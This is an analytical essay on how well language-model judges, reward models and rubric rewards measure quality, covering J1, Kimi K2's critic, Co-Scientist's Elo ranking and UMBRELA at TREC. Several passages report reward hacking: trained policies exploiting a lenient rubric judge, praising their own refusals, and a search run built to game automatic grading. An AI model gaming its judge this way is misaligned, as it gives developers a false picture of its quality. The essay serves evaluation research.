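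Noise in the votes limits how well any judge can predict them, but it does not fully explain why J1's training helped less on votes than on answer keys. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, reached 68.0% on the votes and 76.5% on the answer keys. Training closed about two thirds of the larger J1 model's gap to DeepSeek-R1 on answer keys, but only about a fifth on votes.

Answer keys are a sound test of J1 because it could have failed. The larger judge improved most on MATH problems (12.9 points), as expected from its training data, but it also gained between 4.7 and 6.9 points on each of the other four sources, which include science questions and programming. Training on one kind of checkable answer thus helped with others.

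Some of the gain on JudgeBench comes from consistency. The smaller judge's score rose by 9.7 points when a pair counted only if the judge was right in both orders, but its accuracy averaged over the two orders rose only from about 55% to 57%. It mostly became less likely to change its verdict when the responses switched order, which is useful but different from spotting more errors. The strict reward raised its JudgeBench score further, from 42.0% to 45.4%. The larger judge, trained with the simple reward, still changed its verdict on about a fifth of the pairs.

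RewardBench deserves less weight than the other benchmarks because Whitehouse and colleagues chose their final models by overall accuracy on it (oracle selection). It is also the main support for their claim that J1 achieves "superior results on non-verifiable tasks" compared with DeepSeek-R1. The larger J1 judge beat DeepSeek-R1 on RewardBench's Safety (91.9% to 86.4%) and Chat Hard (90.1% to 83.6%) sections, but trailed it on the human votes (66.3% to 68.0%). The prompts in Chat Hard are open-ended, but most of the labels were fixed when the pairs were made, often by the same method that produced J1's training pairs.

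### What an altered prompt can teach

In Chat Hard, 226 of the 456 pairs compare an answer to the prompt with an answer to a similar but different prompt. These pairs come from LLMBar, a benchmark that Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. J1's 17,000 training pairs from chatbot requests were built the same way. For about half of Chat Hard, the training and test labels therefore share a rule for which response is better, and to that extent the test is circular. The smaller J1 judge's score on Chat Hard rose from 46.1% to 80.3%, which accounts for more than half of its total gain on RewardBench.

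J1's way of making these training pairs comes from Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. They gave a language model a request and a good answer, and told it to write a new request that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical". The model then wrote a high-quality answer to the new request. The "better" answer in each pair is the one that answers the original request, not the altered one.

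The researchers made pairs from 20,582 requests that involved reasoning. For each pair, a judge wrote 15 judgments, and the researchers kept one whose verdict matched the intended winner, if any did. They then trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to imitate the kept judgments. Over five rounds, each improved judge produced the judgments for the next round. The method needs no human preference labels, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats it as a boundary case because people still wrote the original requests.

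Suppose someone asks what to pack for a week of hiking in Norway, and the altered prompt changes hiking to skiing. A judge can pick the intended winner by rejecting the list that includes skis, without assessing whether the hiking list is complete or recommends good boots. Since both answers are meant to be well written, a judge that only detects mismatches can earn the full reward.

The two answers could also differ in length or phrasing in ways unrelated to the prompt, because the model writes the rejected answer after seeing the good one and in the same output as the altered request. Testing on held-out pairs made by the same method would not reveal whether a judge relied on these differences.

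After five rounds, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. Much of the gain came from the Chat Hard section, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2%, while accuracy on the ordinary Chat section fell by one point. Agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbots' replies, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. On HelpSteer2, where people had rated each response, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The judge had therefore learned something that people value, but it improved much more on RewardBench than on either set of human labels.

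The shared construction does not fully explain the gain on Chat Hard. After four rounds of training, the same model scored 77.2% when Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2's human ratings and 80.3% when they used altered prompts. One round of training on altered coding requests lowered the score slightly, to 55.9%. If the judge had simply learned to recognize how the pairs were made, the altered coding requests should have raised the score too.

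In another experiment, the researchers tested whether a judge would improve on other tasks after training only on pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, labelled using answer keys. Accuracy rose by 4.5 points on Reasoning and 10.2 points on Safety, but did not improve on Chat or Chat Hard. The Safety gain is surprising, since nothing in the mathematics pairs shows when to refuse a request. Perhaps practice at giving reasoned verdicts helps a judge apply knowledge it already has.

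Checking whether a response answers the question is still a skill worth teaching. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the wrong response often looks more polished, Zeng and colleagues found that judges based on ChatGPT did worse than chance. They also examined every pair by hand, because an answer to an altered prompt is sometimes a good answer to the original. Wang and colleagues' automatic method had no such check. They discarded pairs on which none of the 15 judgments matched the intended winner, but one mistaken judgment would be enough to keep a mislabelled pair.

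### Correctness as a skill of its own

One reply to these doubts is that judging correctness is a real skill and human votes are a poor way to measure it. Tan and colleagues argue that crowdworkers under time pressure often cannot check a difficult proof or program, and may choose the longer or more plausible-sounding answer. They propose that a judge should first check whether each response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both responses pass. By this standard, a judge that matched the crowd's votes on hard mathematics would sometimes be wrong.

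The reply is convincing for claims about correctness. If a developer wants a judge to reject faulty code, a held-out set of programs with good unit tests is a fairer measure than votes from people who have not run the code. Constructed labels can also be more reliable than votes. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of LLMBar's pairs, compared with 66% for the human raters in AlpacaFarm.

Frick and colleagues extend the argument to preferences by assuming that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. This assumption is reasonable when exactly one of the two answers is correct. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench contain only such pairs, so they don't test how a judge chooses between two correct explanations when one is clear and the other is confusing. They also don't cover requests that have no correct answer.

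An experiment in JudgeBench suggests why skill at judging correctness might not carry over to such requests. Tan and colleagues had models both solve the benchmark's problems and judge answers to them. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3%. The rates differed more within subjects, with GPT-4o better at judging than solving in mathematics and the reverse in programming. Still, the similar overall rates suggest that judges rely heavily on being able to find the answer themselves. J1 writes reference answers, which fits this explanation. A judge can also write a reference wedding speech, but a different speech may be just as good or better.

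### Newer models, new questions and human votes

Judges trained on answer keys can also lose accuracy on checkable tasks when the responses come from newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three training methods to train three models to judge answers to difficult mathematics problems. Each training pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. One set of pairs came from older models that solved 17–26% of the problems, and another from newer models that solved 42–50%.

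All nine judges trained on the older models' answers were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training judges on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so the age of the training data mattered. A stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to see, but that alone would not easily explain why judges trained on newer answers were mostly less accurate on older ones.

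Singh and colleagues tested judges on new answers to training questions and on answers to questions the judges had never seen. The judges were less accurate on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. A test set that reuses training questions can therefore exaggerate a judge's accuracy even if every answer is new. The researchers trained their judges on worked examples from a teacher model, without J1's reinforcement learning, so J1's accuracy might drop by more or less on unseen questions.

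More recent models have improved greatly on answer keys but not by as much at predicting people's votes. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), Kimi-K3 was right on 93.5% of JudgeBench but only 59.0% of Arena-Expert, a set of votes on expert-level prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 22 points lower on JudgeBench, at 71.4%, but slightly higher on Arena-Expert, at 61.9%. These votes are noisy too, so a three-point difference may not mean much, but choosing Kimi-K3 for its higher JudgeBench score would not have improved agreement with voters.

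In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite direction by updating two judges on 31,340 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Their method gives extra weight to mistakes that the judge seems likely to make, based on its internal activity.

| Test | Source of labels | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human preferences | 64.4% → 66.7% | 64.1% → 67.7% |
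| JudgeBench | Answer keys and programs | 56.5% → 57.2% | 60.2% → 62.1% |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | Whether a response follows the prompt | 56.1% → 65.0% | 55.0% → 70.2% |

Training on people's votes did little to improve how well judges assessed correctness, and J1's training did little to improve how well the larger judge predicted votes. The smaller model's gain on JudgeBench was well within the variation between training runs. The large gains on LLMBar show that a judge doesn't need training on altered prompts to learn to check whether a response follows the prompt.

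### From accuracy on pairs to good choices

Developers often use a judge to pick the best of many responses, and a judge's accuracy on pairs can be a poor guide to how well it does this. Suppose a model writes 32 answers, 16 of them right. One judge ranks a wrong answer first, then all the right answers, then the other 15 wrong ones. It correctly orders 240 of the 256 pairs of a right and a wrong answer (94%), but its top choice is wrong. Another judge ranks a right answer first and orders the rest at random. It correctly orders only about 53% of the pairs, but its top choice is right.

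PPE therefore also records how often a judge's top choice is correct as the number of answers grows from 1 to 32. On one set of programming problems, many reward models made worse choices when given more answers. The experiments with gold models showed the same over-optimization, but here unit tests detected it. Whitehouse and colleagues report only accuracy on pairs for J1, so their results don't show how well it would choose among 32 answers or serve as a reward for training a policy.

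The version of J1 that scores responses separately would be convenient for ranking many answers, but its individual scores are coarse. With 70 billion parameters, it agreed with only 50.6% of the human votes in PPE, probably because it often gave both responses the same score. Averaging 32 scores for each response raised this to 65.1%, slightly below the 65.9% the untrained model achieved by comparing the responses directly. Against answer keys, the same averaging raised accuracy from 65.0% to 74.8%, above the main version's 72.9%.

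Frick and colleagues also trained language models with different reward models and let Chatbot Arena users vote on the results. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce language models that users liked less. This is a reason not to choose a reward model by its RewardBench score alone. It doesn't show that a high score is harmful, because the finding dates from 2024 and covers a limited number of reward models.

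A judge can also do well on average but fail on the kind of choice a developer cares about. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on 485 items from RewardBench 2. The judge passed their overall threshold for choosing the labelled answer, but with a strict judging prompt it chose that answer on only 58 of the 154 items that test precise instruction following. The researchers counted ties as misses, so some of these failures may be ties rather than wrong choices. Results also depend on the prompt's wording. On a separate set of 102 items, an older Qwen model chose the labelled answer 82% of the time with a neutral prompt and 59% with a strict one.

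## Kimi K2 and Co-Scientist: from checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Training on answer keys and constructed pairs made the larger J1 judge much better at predicting answer keys but hardly better at predicting people's votes. The developers of Kimi K2 and Co-Scientist nevertheless rely on skill at checkable tasks carrying over to open-ended ones. Moonshot AI uses results from tasks such as mathematics and programming to update the part of its Kimi K2 model that judges creative writing. Google's Co-Scientist ranks research hypotheses with a method that its developers checked on exam questions.

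### Kimi K2's critic

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model with about a trillion parameters that learns from two kinds of reward. For mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, a program checks the answer or runs unit tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model writes several responses as the *actor*, then compares them in pairs and ranks them as the *critic*, and the ranking supplies the reward.

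Before reinforcement learning begins, the team trains the critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. The critic then judges responses using several sets of rubrics, or written criteria. The core rubrics ask whether a response is clear and relevant, keeps the conversation flowing, and sticks to the substance without flattery. To guard against tricks, two stricter rules forbid a response from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why it is a good response. The policies in the gpt-oss-120b study learned to praise their own refusals, and the second rule would catch part of this behavior. The team's data staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request. The critic may weigh most of these criteria against its own "internal priors".

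A critic trained on the actor's older responses may become less accurate as the actor improves and its responses change, which Singh and colleagues found with mathematics judges. The Kimi Team therefore keep updating the critic on the actor's latest responses to tasks with verifiable rewards. They write that this "grounds its more subjective judgments in verifiable data", so that progress on checkable tasks also improves the critic's judgment of tasks without a checker.

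This is plausible for some of the qualities that make a response good. A critic that gets better at finding a false step in a proof may also get better at finding a contradiction in a plot. But an answer key contains no information about whether a story's ending is moving or its dialogue is good, so the updates would not correct a critic that judges these qualities badly. That information has to come from the preference data and the rubrics.

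The Kimi Team acknowledge that, because the rubrics penalize hedging and reward a single clear answer, they may favour confident answers where caution would be better. Updates from checkable tasks seem unlikely to correct this bias, since a mathematics problem with one right answer also rewards committing to it.

A direct test of the claim would be to train two versions of the model, one with the updates and one with a critic frozen beforehand, and have people compare their creative writing without knowing which was which. An easier test would be to measure how often the critic agrees with people about such writing before and after the updates. *Kimi K2* reports neither test. It includes controlled comparisons for the optimizer, the number of attention heads and the rewording of training text, but none for the critic.

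The evaluations of the finished model are favourable but provide little evidence on this point. Kimi K2 won 85.0% of comparisons with the baseline on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge, and the next best model won 72.8%. The small policy that had learned to refuse requests scored even higher on that part, so a high score there does not show that people would like the writing. On an in-house set of Chinese requests, Kimi K2 beat three rival models 60–65% of the time and lost about 17% of the time, but the team do not specify whether people or a model judged the responses.

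In July 2025, more than 3,000 blind human votes in Chatbot Arena placed Kimi K2 fifth overall and first among open models. This is good evidence that people like the model's responses, but it doesn't show how much the critic contributed, because Kimi K2 also differs from its rivals in size, training data and much else.

### Co-Scientist's tournament

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 models. A scientist writes a research goal, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia. One agent proposes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third ranks them. A fourth writes new hypotheses by improving or combining the top-ranked ones. A fifth summarizes recurring criticisms and adds the summary to the other agents' instructions.

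The ranking uses Elo ratings, a system devised for chess players. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. The ranking agent compares two hypotheses, through a simulated scientific debate if they rank highly, and picks a winner. In the standard form of Elo, hypothesis A's expected chance of beating B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. After the contest, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. With K = 32, a common value in chess, a hypothesis rated 1400 that beats one rated 1200 gains 8 points, because the system expected it to win. If it loses, it drops 24.

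This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, and the ratings are again only relative. The loser gives up as many points as the winner gains, so the average stays at 1200 no matter how good the hypotheses are. In Co-Scientist, Gemini's judgment decides who gains the points, whereas in chess the result of the game does.

### Elo ratings on questions with answers

Because the rating guides the whole system, Gottweis and colleagues checked whether it was related to quality. They gave Co-Scientist each question from GPQA diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as a research goal. They then grouped the responses by rating into 50-point bands and calculated the share of correct answers in each band. To show how hard the questions in each band were, they also had Gemini on its own answer each question 32 times.

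Responses with higher ratings were right more often on average. The top-rated response to each question was right 78.4% of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence that the ranking works, since choosing at random would have done as well if 78% of all responses had been right. The rise in accuracy with rating is better evidence, and a further analysis that focused on each question found a similar trend by rank.

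This is a sound test of the ranking on questions of this kind, because the answer key scored the responses and the ratings could have been unrelated to it. The result is harder to extend to research. On an exam question, the ranking agent can pick the right response by working out the answer, and Tan and colleagues found that models judge such answers about as well as they solve the problems. On an open research question, nobody knows the answer yet. A good hypothesis should also be new, which is no advantage in a multiple-choice exam.

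A test in the supplement comes closer to research. The researchers asked Co-Scientist to rediscover the hypotheses of 200 biology papers posted after Gemini's training data ended, without access to the papers. They then measured the probability that the reviewing agent scored a random right idea above a random wrong one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The probability was 0.521, and it rose to 0.597 with guidance from the agent that summarizes recurring criticisms. On GPQA, it was 0.629 without that guidance and 0.634 with it. These results are based on review scores rather than Elo ratings, but they suggest that Gemini was worse at recognizing a good idea in recent biology than a right answer in an exam.

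The ideas in the same papers were already published, yet without web search the reviewing agent gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10. With search, which could find the papers, the average fell to 2.38. Search therefore helps Co-Scientist reject old ideas. The test included no ideas known to be new, so it could not measure how well the agent recognizes those.

### Elo ratings on open research goals

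Gottweis and colleagues then used Elo ratings for 203 research goals that had no answer key, mostly in biomedicine. They divided each run into ten periods. The rating of the best hypothesis and the average rating of the top ten were both higher in later periods. They interpret this as hypotheses improving with more computing time.

The judge that supplied these ratings had also shaped the hypotheses. The agent that writes new versions starts from those the ranking agent ranked highly, and the other agents' instructions include lessons from earlier debates. Later hypotheses have therefore had more opportunity to adapt to what the judge rates highly. The ratings could rise in the same way if the judge favored long lists of molecular pathways over feasible experiments. They could also have stayed flat, so the experiment does test whether Co-Scientist can improve by its own judge's standard.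 But the validation is circular in that no result could have shown that the standard was wrong.

In a second analysis, seven biomedical experts wrote 15 difficult research goals and gave their best guess at a solution to each. The researchers entered these guesses in a tournament with hypotheses from Co-Scientist and answers from five other models. Co-Scientist eventually received the highest ratings, and the paper describes its hypotheses as higher in quality than the experts'. The tournament favoured Co-Scientist because it had refined its hypotheses over many rounds using the ranking agent's verdicts, while the experts' guesses had not been refined this way.

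The researchers caution that the ratings are "not based on independent ground truth". When Co-Scientist started from the experts' guesses, the refined versions eventually earned higher ratings than the hypotheses it produced alone. The researchers call this result preliminary and ask for more objective measures than the current rankings.

### Expert ratings and laboratory tests

For 11 of the 15 goals, the experts who wrote them compared outputs from Co-Scientist and three other models without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist received the highest average ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). It also had the best average preference rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Four equally good systems would each average 2.5. With 11 goals, the standard error of that average is about 0.34, so chance could easily produce 2.36.

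The experts did not rank their own guesses, so the comparison does not support the claim that Co-Scientist surpassed them. It also compares different systems, so it does not test the Elo ranking. For that, experts would have to compare high-rated and low-rated hypotheses from the same Co-Scientist run.

In a larger exercise, nine cancer and blood specialists from a single institution rated 78 of Co-Scientist's proposals for new uses of existing drugs, mostly favourably. Two groups rated the same proposals, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.745, so specialists can judge such proposals fairly consistently. However, another clinician had already removed proposals that seemed implausible, which Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge may have raised the ratings.

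The laboratory tests do not depend on anyone's opinion of the hypotheses. Several concern acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer.

| Subject | How the candidates reached the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for AML | Specialists chose 5 from the 30 top-ranked | 3 of 5 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML | Specialists reviewed the ranked list and chose 3 | 1 of 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
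| Drug combinations for AML | Co-Scientist proposed 7 | 5 of 7 had a combined effect beyond the expected one in one type of leukaemia cell, 3 of 7 in another |
| Treatment targets for liver scarring | Experts chose 3 top-ranked targets | Drugs against 2 of 3 reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue |
| How certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species | Researchers posed a question they had already answered but not published | The top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding |

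These tests could have gone badly, and several candidates did fail, so the results are good evidence that Co-Scientist, working with specialists, can find ideas worth testing. They are much weaker evidence for the ranking, because specialists used their own knowledge to choose the single drugs and liver targets from ranked lists. Without results for low-ranked candidates, no one can tell how much the ranking helped. Three successes in five would be impressive if specialists choosing from the bottom of the list had one success in ten, but the ranking would have added nothing if they had three in five there too.

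A laboratory could measure the difference by testing drugs picked at random from both ends of the list. If 12 of 20 high-ranked drugs worked and only 4 of 20 low-ranked ones did, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The bacterial result is the most direct support for the ranking because the top-ranked hypothesis was right, but it concerns a single question.

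The success among the drugs without earlier evidence was also partial. KIRA6 halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for non-leukaemic control cells. But two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so they were less sensitive than the control cells, which a treatment should spare.

Google has since extended this kind of testing. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated reactor and used its instructions to make a layered material resembling the intended one. This tests what the system can produce, but not whether the ideas it ranked higher are better than the ones it ranked lower.

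### Rubric rewards under outside judges

Kimi K2's core rubrics apply to requests of many kinds. Other developers write a separate rubric for each request, which gives training a reward on questions in medicine or science that have no short answer to check. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

R = Σₖ wₖgₖ / Σₖ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and gₖ is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might give 5 points for stating when to call a doctor, 3 for explaining how to prevent dehydration and 2 for warning against aspirin. A response with the first and third earns 0.7.

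In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether gains in this reward persist under a different judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the training judge. They then scored the responses on the same rubrics with a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

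With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The researchers measured the share of criteria newly accepted by GPT-4o-mini, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected. Over training, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the training reward and the panel's scores rose together, and the corresponding share stayed between 15% and 28%.

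The training judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judges accepted responses that met only some of a criterion with several parts, gave credit for points that a response only implied, and accepted responses that were on topic but did not make the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, divided among the groups in nearly the same proportions.

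A better judge did not solve the whole problem. After the model's medical training with gpt-oss-120b, the panel of three models compared its responses with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. It rated the trained model's responses as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The rubrics help explain this, since about 90% of their weight rewarded a response for including something. Adding another fact or disclaimer could earn points, while a false or irrelevant sentence seldom lost any.

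Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel members matched human graders on individual criteria about as well as human graders match each other, but that check does not cover the comparisons of overall quality. They also acknowledge that the panel may share errors with the judges it checks. They trained each version of the model only once.

Changing the judge can also shrink a gain without removing it. In *Autorubric* (2026), one Gemini model supplied both the training reward and the final scores, and the average score on 81 prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When GPT-5.4-mini scored new responses from the same two models, the average rose from 0.772 to 0.795, a gain of 0.023 instead of 0.039. Both the judge and the responses had changed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the original gain came from suiting the Gemini judge.

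*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Researchers at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to reword questions so that a search system finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewordings and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric. The gains from training remained when two judges assessed the results without the rubric.

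However, those judges could see the correct answers. The questions came from Natural Questions, a public dataset with known answers, and part of the training reward depended on whether the search had found a passage containing the answer. The experiment fairly tests the rubric on questions with an answer key. But it was motivated by financial search, where the researchers say no such key exists, so the transfer claim remains untested.

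Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from open-ended tasks to checkable ones. They trained a model on rubrics derived from scientific documents, and it improved on four benchmarks of mathematics and science questions with answer keys. These benchmarks don't measure whether people would prefer the trained model's open-ended answers.

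Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small judges to predict whether a response meets a criterion, then tested whether this skill transfers to other tasks and subjects. The results suggest that it does. The labels still recorded only whether a response met a given criterion, so the test doesn't show whether meeting the criteria makes a response good.

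### Agreement among judges and independent outcomes

Gottweis and colleagues also had four language models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, rank the outputs for the 15 expert goals. All four preferred Co-Scientist's outputs. Their agreement makes it less likely that the result came from a quirk of one model, but it is still much weaker evidence than a laboratory test.

All four judges read the same proposal, which contains no measurement of whether the drug stops leukaemia cells from growing. A judge can compare the proposal with published research, but failed experiments often go unpublished, which Gottweis and colleagues list as a limitation of Co-Scientist. If the literature makes a drug look more effective than it is, every judge that relies on it may be misled in the same way, and a test on cells can show that they are all wrong.

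Judges can also agree because they share instructions. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, all three panel members leaned towards the trained model when they used the rubrics and towards the original when they did not. A researcher who ran only one of these comparisons would have seen three leading models agree, and the conclusion would have depended on which comparison it was.

Adding judges does not reliably help. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging the Judges* that a plain average of several judges' scores was no better as a training reward than the best single judge. A method that gave more weight to confident judges and dropped responses on which they disagreed did improve on the single judge. But dropping disagreements cannot remove a mistake that all the judges make, and Bhattarai and colleagues note that averaging does not remove correlated errors.

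Even a human check is less independent if the reviewers see the model judges' verdicts first. In *QUBRIC* (2026), people reviewed 100 judgments about whether responses met rubric criteria, and four model judges matched the resulting labels 75–86% of the time. The reviewers could read existing judges' labels and reasoning before deciding, which may have drawn them towards those labels.

An independent outcome may still differ from the target. Binimetinib, one of the drugs that specialists chose from Co-Scientist's list, inhibited most of the leukaemia cell types at very low concentrations. In an earlier clinical trial, the drug alone had limited effect in heavily treated patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it at the start of treatment instead, a use that the cell tests could not assess.

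## UMBRELA at TREC: one model as search component and assessor

In Co-Scientist's tournaments, one model helped shape the hypotheses and also rated them. This may have inflated the ratings, but there were no human ratings of the same hypotheses to show by how much. In a 2024 search-engine competition, people and a language model graded results from the same systems, so any such inflation can be measured there.

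### How TREC scores a search system

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) every year since 1991. TREC gives research teams a fixed collection of documents and a list of search requests, called *topics*. A team's system returns a ranked list of documents for each topic, and the full set of lists is called a *run*. NIST pools the top documents from all the runs, and assessors grade each one. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) estimates that grading for a typical task takes six contractors two to four weeks.

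A common relevance scale runs from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (devoted to the query, with an exact answer). In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) give the example query "when was the salvation army founded". NIST's assessors gave a 3 to a passage that dates the founding to 1865 and a 0 to one that gives only the date the name came into use.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) turns the grades into a score between 0 and 1. It multiplies the grade of the result in position i by a weight of 1/log₂(i + 1), adds up the products, and divides by the total for the best possible order. The weights for the first three positions are 1, 0.63 and 0.5.

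Suppose people grade passages A, B and C as 3, 1 and 0, while a model grades them 2, 3 and 0.

| Order of results | NDCG from human grades | NDCG from the model's grades |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, B (a system's original order) | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| B, A, C (re-ranked by the model's grades) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C (best order by human grades) | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Re-ranking with the model improves the results from 0.66 to 0.80 by human grades. But the model's own grades overstate the improvement and place the re-ranked list above the one people consider best.

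Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table's two columns rank two pairs in the same order and one pair in the opposite order, so their tau is 0.33.

### The case for automatic labels

In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 re-grade the pool from a 2021 TREC task with 63 runs. GPT-3.5 labeled only 42% of the passages that the assessors considered relevant as relevant. Yet its labels and the human labels ranked the runs similarly by NDCG (tau = 0.86). Errors on single passages can largely cancel when a score averages over many topics, as long as they affect all systems alike.

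Each of these labels cost about one cent, compared with 25 cents for a human label in an earlier project. Faggioli and colleagues still advised against removing people. They warned that if the same model both retrieved and graded documents, its score would be inflated, possibly to a perfect score, and systems built on different principles might be at a disadvantage. They also argued that only the people who use search results can say how useful they are.

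The next year, *UMBRELA* (2024) introduced an open-source version of the method that Microsoft's Bing uses to label search results. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads a query and a passage and returns a grade. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) tested it during TREC 2024, in a task where systems find passages that a language model can use to write an answer. The topics were new, so GPT-4o could not have learned the human grades in training.

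The researchers compared fully manual grading, fully automatic grading and two combinations of them. Across 77 runs, the manual and automatic rankings had a tau of 0.89, and adding people to the automatic process did not raise it. They concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness".

That is about as much agreement as people reach with each other. Faggioli and colleagues cite an older TREC experiment in which two sets of human judgments gave a tau of 0.90. The comparison is rough, because the older experiment used different runs and a different measure, and the 2024 study had no second set of human labels.

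Upadhyay and colleagues also found that UMBRELA often graded passages higher than the assessors did, partly because GPT-4o drew inferences that a person would consider unwarranted. Leniency towards all systems need not change their ranking. But tau was only 0.55 on individual topics, so the close overall agreement depends on averaging across topics.

Automatic grading also makes it practical to use more topics. NIST's assessors fully graded 27 topics by hand, while UMBRELA covered 301. If topics vary independently, an average over 301 has about 30% of the sampling error of an average over 27. But adding topics does not reduce a bias that recurs on every topic, so the advantage depends on whether UMBRELA's errors favour some systems over others.

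### Disagreement at the top of the ranking

Clarke and Dietz, who had both worked on the 2023 paper with Faggioli, argued in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024) that the errors do favour some systems. They pointed out that a high tau is easy to reach when some runs are much worse than others, since any reasonable grader can tell these apart. They therefore recalculated tau for the runs that people had ranked highest.

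They then simulated every team adopting UMBRELA by re-ordering the results of every run by UMBRELA's grades. They scored the new lists using both UMBRELA's labels and human labels. The table shows tau between the ranking of runs under UMBRELA's labels and the ranking under human labels, both before and after the re-ordering.

| Runs compared | Original runs | Runs re-ranked with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
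| All 75 in the reanalysis | 0.89 | – |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Among the top 20 original runs, human and UMBRELA labels disagreed about which run was better in 24% of pairs. The run ranked first by UMBRELA's labels came fifth by human labels, and the run ranked first by human labels came sixth by UMBRELA's. Researchers mostly use old TREC collections to show that a new method beats the best existing ones, so a grader that reliably separates good systems from poor ones may still be of little help to them.

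Part of the disagreement must be noise, because the best runs have similar scores and the human ranking is based on 27 topics. Neither paper gives error bars for these figures. A second team of assessors would also disagree with the first more often about the top 20 than about all 75, but no one has measured how much more often. The 0.51 shows that the overall 0.89 is a poor guide to agreement about the best systems, but it doesn't show that UMBRELA ranks them worse than another group of people would.

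### Runs that contain a judge

Clarke's team had also entered a run designed to exploit automatic grading. They collected the top 20 results from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and had it compare the highest-graded passages in pairs. The resulting run ranked 5th by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels.

The team took their prompt from the 2023 experiment rather than from UMBRELA, so keeping UMBRELA's prompt secret would have given little protection. Keeping the model secret might not help much either, since *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) found that DeepSeek V3 gave results comparable to GPT-4o's.

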